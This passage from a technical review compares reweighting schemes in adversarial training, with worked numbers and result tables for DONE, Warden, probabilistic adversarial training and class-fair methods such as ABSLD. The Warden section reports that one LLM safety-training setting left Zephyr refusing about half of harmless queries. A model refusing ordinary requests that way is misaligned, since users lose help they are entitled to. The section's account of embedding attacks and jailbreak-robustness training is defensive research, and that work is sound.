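| τ = 1 | 5% | 6% | 11% | 78% |

Substituting these weights into the objective gives τ log((1/n) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/τ)), which lies between the average loss and the largest one. For the four examples, it is 1.30 at τ = 5 and 1.86 at τ = 1, compared with an average of 1.18 and a maximum of 3. Its gradient is the sum of the examples' gradients, each multiplied by its weight, so a trainer can compute the weights, hold them constant and take an ordinary gradient step.

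With cross-entropy, exp(ℓ/τ) equals p_y raised to the power −1/τ. At τ = 1, the raw weight is 1/p_y, which is 3.0 for the perturbed cat and 1.05 for an image whose true class keeps a probability of 0.95. Safe images therefore keep a raw weight of about one. If the earlier batch of ten has true-class probabilities of 0.3 for two images, 0.5 for the third and 0.9 for the seven guarded ones, the guarded images hold 47% of the total weight, compared with 0.002% under GAIRAT. The effective sample size is 7.8 instead of 2.8. But the formula sets no upper limit, and an image with p_y = 0.001 has a raw weight of 1,000.

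### DONE and its results

Sow and colleagues' method, DONE, is "doubly robust" because it trains against both the worst perturbation of each image and the worst weighting of the images. They write it as a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another. The inner one finds the perturbations and the outer one trains the network, and the two may use different losses. The gradient for the network then includes a term for how the attack's final perturbation would change with the network's parameters. A hard limit on the perturbation can leave that change undefined, so they add a penalty that grows without bound as the perturbation nears the limit.

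The sum in the weight formula also runs over the whole training set, but training uses only one batch at a time, so DONE divides by a running average over recent batches. A batch of unusually hard images then causes a larger update, whereas GAIRAT gives every batch the same total weight. Sow and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to a point where the gradient is zero, assuming that each attack has a single best perturbation. That isn't guaranteed for large networks, and the theorem doesn't cover accuracy on new images.

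They report these accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The third column is the PGD-20 accuracy on the three most vulnerable classes. DONE-GD and DONE-ADAM differ in the optimiser that searches for the perturbation.

| | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-20, weakest classes | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 82.10 | 49.29 | 28.35 | 45.22 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 37.45 | 41.10 |
| MAIL | 83.47 | 55.12 | 37.30 | 44.08 |
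| DONE-GD | 82.91 | 57.65 | 40.13 | 45.58 |
| DONE-ADAM | 82.25 | 58.51 | 40.36 | 44.20 |

DONE-GD scores 8.4 points higher than AT under PGD but only 0.4 points higher under AutoAttack, where DONE-ADAM scores a point lower than AT. Under AutoAttack, only DONE-GD beats all the other methods, although Sow and colleagues say their methods do so on every measure of robustness.

The most important result here is the improvement on the weakest classes, but it was measured only with PGD. GAIRAT also gains nine points on those classes under PGD, yet its overall accuracy under AutoAttack is four points below AT's. The weakest classes may therefore be harder to attack, or PGD may just be worse at attacking them. Reporting AutoAttack accuracy by class would show which, and would need no extra attack runs because AutoAttack has to run on those images anyway.

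DONE does better on some other datasets. Under AutoAttack, DONE-ADAM reaches 49.13% on SVHN, compared with 46.27% for AT, and 34.59% on STL-10, a small set of object photographs, compared with 32.58%. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, the two are nearly equal (57.70% and 57.83%). The two gains, of two to three points, are larger than any VIR-AT achieved over its own baseline. However, the tables don't show how much results vary between runs, and the best version of DONE differs by dataset.

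Sow and colleagues also made CIFAR-10 unbalanced, so that some classes had only a fifth as many training images as others. AT's accuracy under PGD attack on the three weakest classes fell to 6.25%. DONE-GD raised it to 17.19%, but GAIRAT did almost as well (16.9%).

### The same weights for language models

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) applies this weighting to chatbots that should refuse harmful requests. Changing the words of a prompt during training is slow, so existing methods perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. The attack pushes the model towards a harmful answer, and training makes a refusal more likely despite the perturbation. The paper's method, Warden, keeps this attack and replaces only the plain average of the losses in each batch.

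Warden limits the KL divergence directly, to a radius chosen in advance, and the losses then determine τ. For the four examples above, a radius of 0.1 gives τ ≈ 2.7 and puts 45% of the weight on the hardest example. This calculation ignores a penalty that Warden adds for numerical stability. One version of Warden solves for τ in every batch, and another learns it gradually along with the model.

The table shows results for the version that solves for τ, added to two existing training methods, CAT and CAPO. Attack success is an average over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks and two automated attacks, and lower is better. The last two columns give scores on 40 simple, harmless queries. All figures are percentages.

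| | Attack success, equal weights | Attack success, Warden | Harmless, equal weights | Harmless, Warden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 | 6.25 | 90 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.75 | 100 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0 | 0.1 | 85 | 97.5 |
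| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.25 | 4.5 | 100 | 100 |

The result for Mistral with CAPO is the most convincing. Attack success fell by more than half, and the model still answered harmless queries. Human-written jailbreaks, which use no gradients, succeeded 7.5% of the time, down from 29%, so gradient masking can't explain the improvement.

On Zephyr with CAPO, attack success also nearly halves, but so does the score on harmless queries. A model that refuses half of all harmless queries will also refuse more harmful ones, whether or not the weighting has made it more robust to attacks. The version that learns τ had a similar problem on Llama-3 with CAT, where attack success fell to zero and the score on harmless queries fell to 65%. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, would not have revealed this, since MMLU scores changed by less than two points in all seven comparisons.

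The smaller gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues used 40 harmful requests. They tested two copies of Llama-3 trained with plain CAT, and measured attack success of 6.25% on the copy they trained themselves and 1.25% on one already published. That difference is larger than Warden's gain on the same model.

Their ablations on Mistral with CAPO suggest that the strength of the weighting matters a lot. Attack success was lowest at a radius of about 0.1 and rose again beyond that, which they attribute to too much weight on a few high-loss examples. They also compared ways of choosing the dual variable that sets τ. Keeping it at 5 throughout training gave an attack success of 53.6%, which is worse than with equal weights. Learning it from a starting value of 5 gave 36.9%, and solving for it in each batch gave 20.6%.

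### What the weights assume about the attacker

Standard adversarial training assumes that the attacker chooses the perturbation and that images arrive at their usual frequencies. DRO lets the attacker choose the images too, within limits. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* assumes a weaker threat than either, because it targets perturbations that occur by chance, such as sensor noise. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir therefore give less weight to high losses, using exp(−βℓ), which is the DRO formula with a negative τ.

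The method samples perturbations near a single image and favours those with a high loss by a factor of exp(cℓ). Weighting each sample by exp(−cℓ) cancels that factor, so the weighted average matches the average over random perturbations. Because the weight only corrects for how one image's perturbations were sampled, it gives no reason to treat some images as more important than others.

To save compute, however, the method draws only one perturbation per image and compares weights across a batch of different images. A correct comparison would need another factor for each image, one that is large for vulnerable images and very hard to calculate. Without it, the weights would shift towards the easiest images. With Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir's c of 0.42, the hardest of the four examples would have 11% of the weight. They avoid this by replacing c with β = 0.001, which gives that example 24.95%.

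These weights are practically equal. A loss would have to reach 100 before its weight fell by a tenth, so it's hard to see how the weights could have produced the reported three-point gain on CIFAR-100. The other ablations also look like variation between runs. In training with a one-step attack, a wide network's PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0% without the weights and 42.63% with them. Most likely, catastrophic overfitting happened by chance in the first run and not in the second.

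The sampling improves resistance to random perturbations but lowers accuracy under attack, with or without the weights. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with the full method resisted 80.62% of the largest random perturbations, compared with 77.03% for standard adversarial training. Its PGD-20 accuracy was 32.53%, compared with 45.80%. Without the weights, the figures were 79.81% and 32.15%. This trade-off may be acceptable if the model will face only random noise, but it is a poor one if an adversary is expected.

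### Classes that remain easy to attack

Accuracy also differs widely between classes, which the test-set average doesn't show. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, its clean accuracy was 94.57% on average and 86.30% on the worst class. After standard adversarial training, clean accuracy was 84.03% on average and 63.90% on the worst class, and the corresponding figures under AutoAttack were 46.44% and 16.80%. Sow and colleagues quote a similar gap from earlier work, with robust accuracy of 49% on average and 14% on the weakest class.

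A class weight multiplies the loss of every image in a class. One rule that Zhao and colleagues use updates these weights after every epoch. It subtracts the average robust loss over classes from each class's robust loss, divides the differences by the largest absolute difference, and adds a small multiple of the results to the weights. Suppose the losses are 1.8 for cats, 1.4 for dogs and 0.7 for ships. The average is 1.3 and the largest absolute difference is 0.6, so with a step of 0.05 the cat weight rises by 0.042, the dog weight rises by 0.008 and the ship weight falls by 0.05. The rule keeps every weight between 5/6 and 2.5, so no class can have more than three times the weight of another.

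Class weights, like any fixed weights that depend on the label, shift the network's predictions towards the favoured classes. Giving cats more weight can therefore improve accuracy on cats but reduce it on dogs, and average accuracy can fall.

Zhao and colleagues compared many such methods under AutoAttack. The methods in the lower half of the table learn from a larger robust network, the teacher. Accuracies are in per cent:

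| | What varies by class | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | Nothing | 46.44 | 16.80 |
| TRADES | Nothing | 48.17 | 25.90 |
| BAT | Weights | 48.18 | 20.70 |
| WAT | Weights | 45.97 | 29.50 |
| FRL | Weights and perturbation limits | 46.54 | 28.10 |
| DAFA | Weights and perturbation limits | 48.05 | 29.00 |
| RSLAD (teacher) | Nothing | 51.25 | 25.50 |
| Fair-RSLAD (teacher) | Weights | 50.69 | 25.40 |
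| ABSLD (teacher) | Soft labels | 50.25 | 31.00 |
| ABSLD (teacher) | Soft labels and weights | 49.96 | 31.80 |
| ABSLD (teacher) | Soft labels, weights and perturbation limits | 49.17 | 35.00 |

WAT and FRL raise accuracy on the worst class by more than 11 points over AT and barely change the average. These gains persist under AutoAttack, unlike those of GAIRAT and MAIL-AT. But much of the improvement doesn't require class weights, since plain TRADES reaches a worst-class accuracy of 25.90%.

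The five teacher-based rows allow a cleaner comparison. Fair-RSLAD adds class weights to RSLAD, based on how many PGD steps it takes to fool the network on images of each class, much like GAIRAT's κ. This didn't improve the worst-class score. Changing the soft labels on the same base raised that score by 5.5 points. Adding class weights to that gained another 0.8 points, and adding different perturbation limits gained another 3.2. The weights had the smallest effect of the three changes, at least with these settings.

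Small differences in the last column are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so at 30% accuracy the standard error is about 1.4 points, roughly the size of ABSLD's lead over WAT. Worst-class accuracy also fluctuates during training, so Zhao and colleagues chose each checkpoint by the mean of its average and worst-class robustness.

### Changing the labels or the perturbations

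ABSLD, the method of Zhao and colleagues, changes the training targets, which are soft labels taken from a teacher model's output. A soft label gives some probability to the wrong classes. Dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature below one sharpens the label, and a temperature above one flattens it. ABSLD lowers the temperature for classes with an above-average loss and raises it for the others, within a range of 0.5 to 5.

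If the teacher's logits for a cat picture are 2, 1 and 0, the target for "cat" is 0.867 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.665 at 1 and 0.402 at 5. The size of the true-class gradient is the difference between the target and the student's probability, so for a student that gives "cat" a probability of 0.331, it falls from 0.54 to 0.33 to 0.07. In this respect, the temperature resembles a weight. But it also determines where learning stops, because the gradient vanishes once the student matches the target, whereas a small weight on an ordinary label only slows the student's progress towards a probability of one. This may be why Zhao and colleagues found less overfitting with soft labels than with weights.

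The idea also works without a teacher. With fixed label smoothing, Zhao and colleagues took 5% of the probability away from the true label in hard classes and 35% in easy ones, instead of 20% in every class. On the two hardest classes, accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while average accuracy stayed at about 52%. When they adjusted the smoothing during training, worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 18.00% to 25.70% and the average fell from 47.16% to 46.09%.

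On CIFAR-100, both RSLAD and ABSLD left the worst tenth of the classes almost undefended against AutoAttack. ABSLD raised average accuracy on these classes from 3.70% with RSLAD to 5.60%, while overall accuracy fell from 26.46% to 25.39%.

Another option is to train some classes against larger perturbations. Suppose a single number describes each image, with cats at −1 and ships at +1. If training allows perturbations of 0.3 for cats and 0.1 for ships, the perturbed cats reach −0.7 and the perturbed ships 0.9. A boundary halfway between them lies at 0.1 instead of 0, so cats can be perturbed further before they are misclassified. ABSLD's last variant similarly uses a limit of up to 16/255 for hard classes and slightly less than 8/255 for easy ones.

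*Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for training sets in which a few classes have most of the images. It starts from the difference between the average loss on the actual data and the loss if every class were equally common. If 90% of the images belong to a class with a loss of 0.4 and 10% to one with a loss of 0.8, the average training loss is 0.44, but the loss is 0.60 against an attacker who ignores class frequencies. Training can therefore lower the average loss while leaving the loss on the rare class high.

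RobustLT, a method from Zhang, Guo and colleagues, uses larger perturbations for rare classes and smaller ones for common classes, and can be added to existing adversarial training methods. In a simplified model with two classes, they show that the perturbations help when large enough to reverse an image's weak features but too small to reverse its strong ones, because training then shifts the classifier towards the strong features. They report better robustness and better balance between classes on several long-tailed datasets.

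### When the worst examples are mislabelled

Mislabelled images can gain even more weight under the DRO formula than under GAIRAT. Suppose that 1% of the training images are mislabelled, that the network gives their wrong labels a probability of 0.001, and that it gives every other image's label a probability of 0.5. At τ = 1, the raw weights are 1,000 and 2, so the mislabelled images hold

(0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 2) ≈ 83%

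of the total weight. As the network improves on the correctly labelled images, their weights fall and the share grows. It reaches 90% when the network gives their labels a probability of 0.9. As with GAIRAT, the share falls only once the network has learned the wrong labels.

At τ = 5, the mislabelled images hold only 3.4% of the weight, but no fixed τ limits their share, because the loss on a single image can grow indefinitely. A fixed radius, as in Warden, limits it. If the KL divergence from equal weights can't exceed 0.1, 1% of the examples can't hold more than about 8% of the weight, however high their losses. These figures come from the formulas, not from an experiment with wrong labels, but they are a good reason to prefer a radius to a fixed τ when nobody has checked the labels.

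Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir give protection against mislabelled data as one reason for lowering the weight of high losses. Their method does lower the weight of mislabelled images with high losses, but with β = 0.001, such an image with a loss of 6.9 keeps more than 99% of its weight.

Class weights are less sensitive to scattered labelling errors because they depend on an average over thousands of images. In the example above, mislabelling 1% of a class raises its average loss by only 0.06. But if the errors are concentrated in one class, that class will look unusually hard to defend, and the trainer will give more weight to all its images, including the mislabelled ones.
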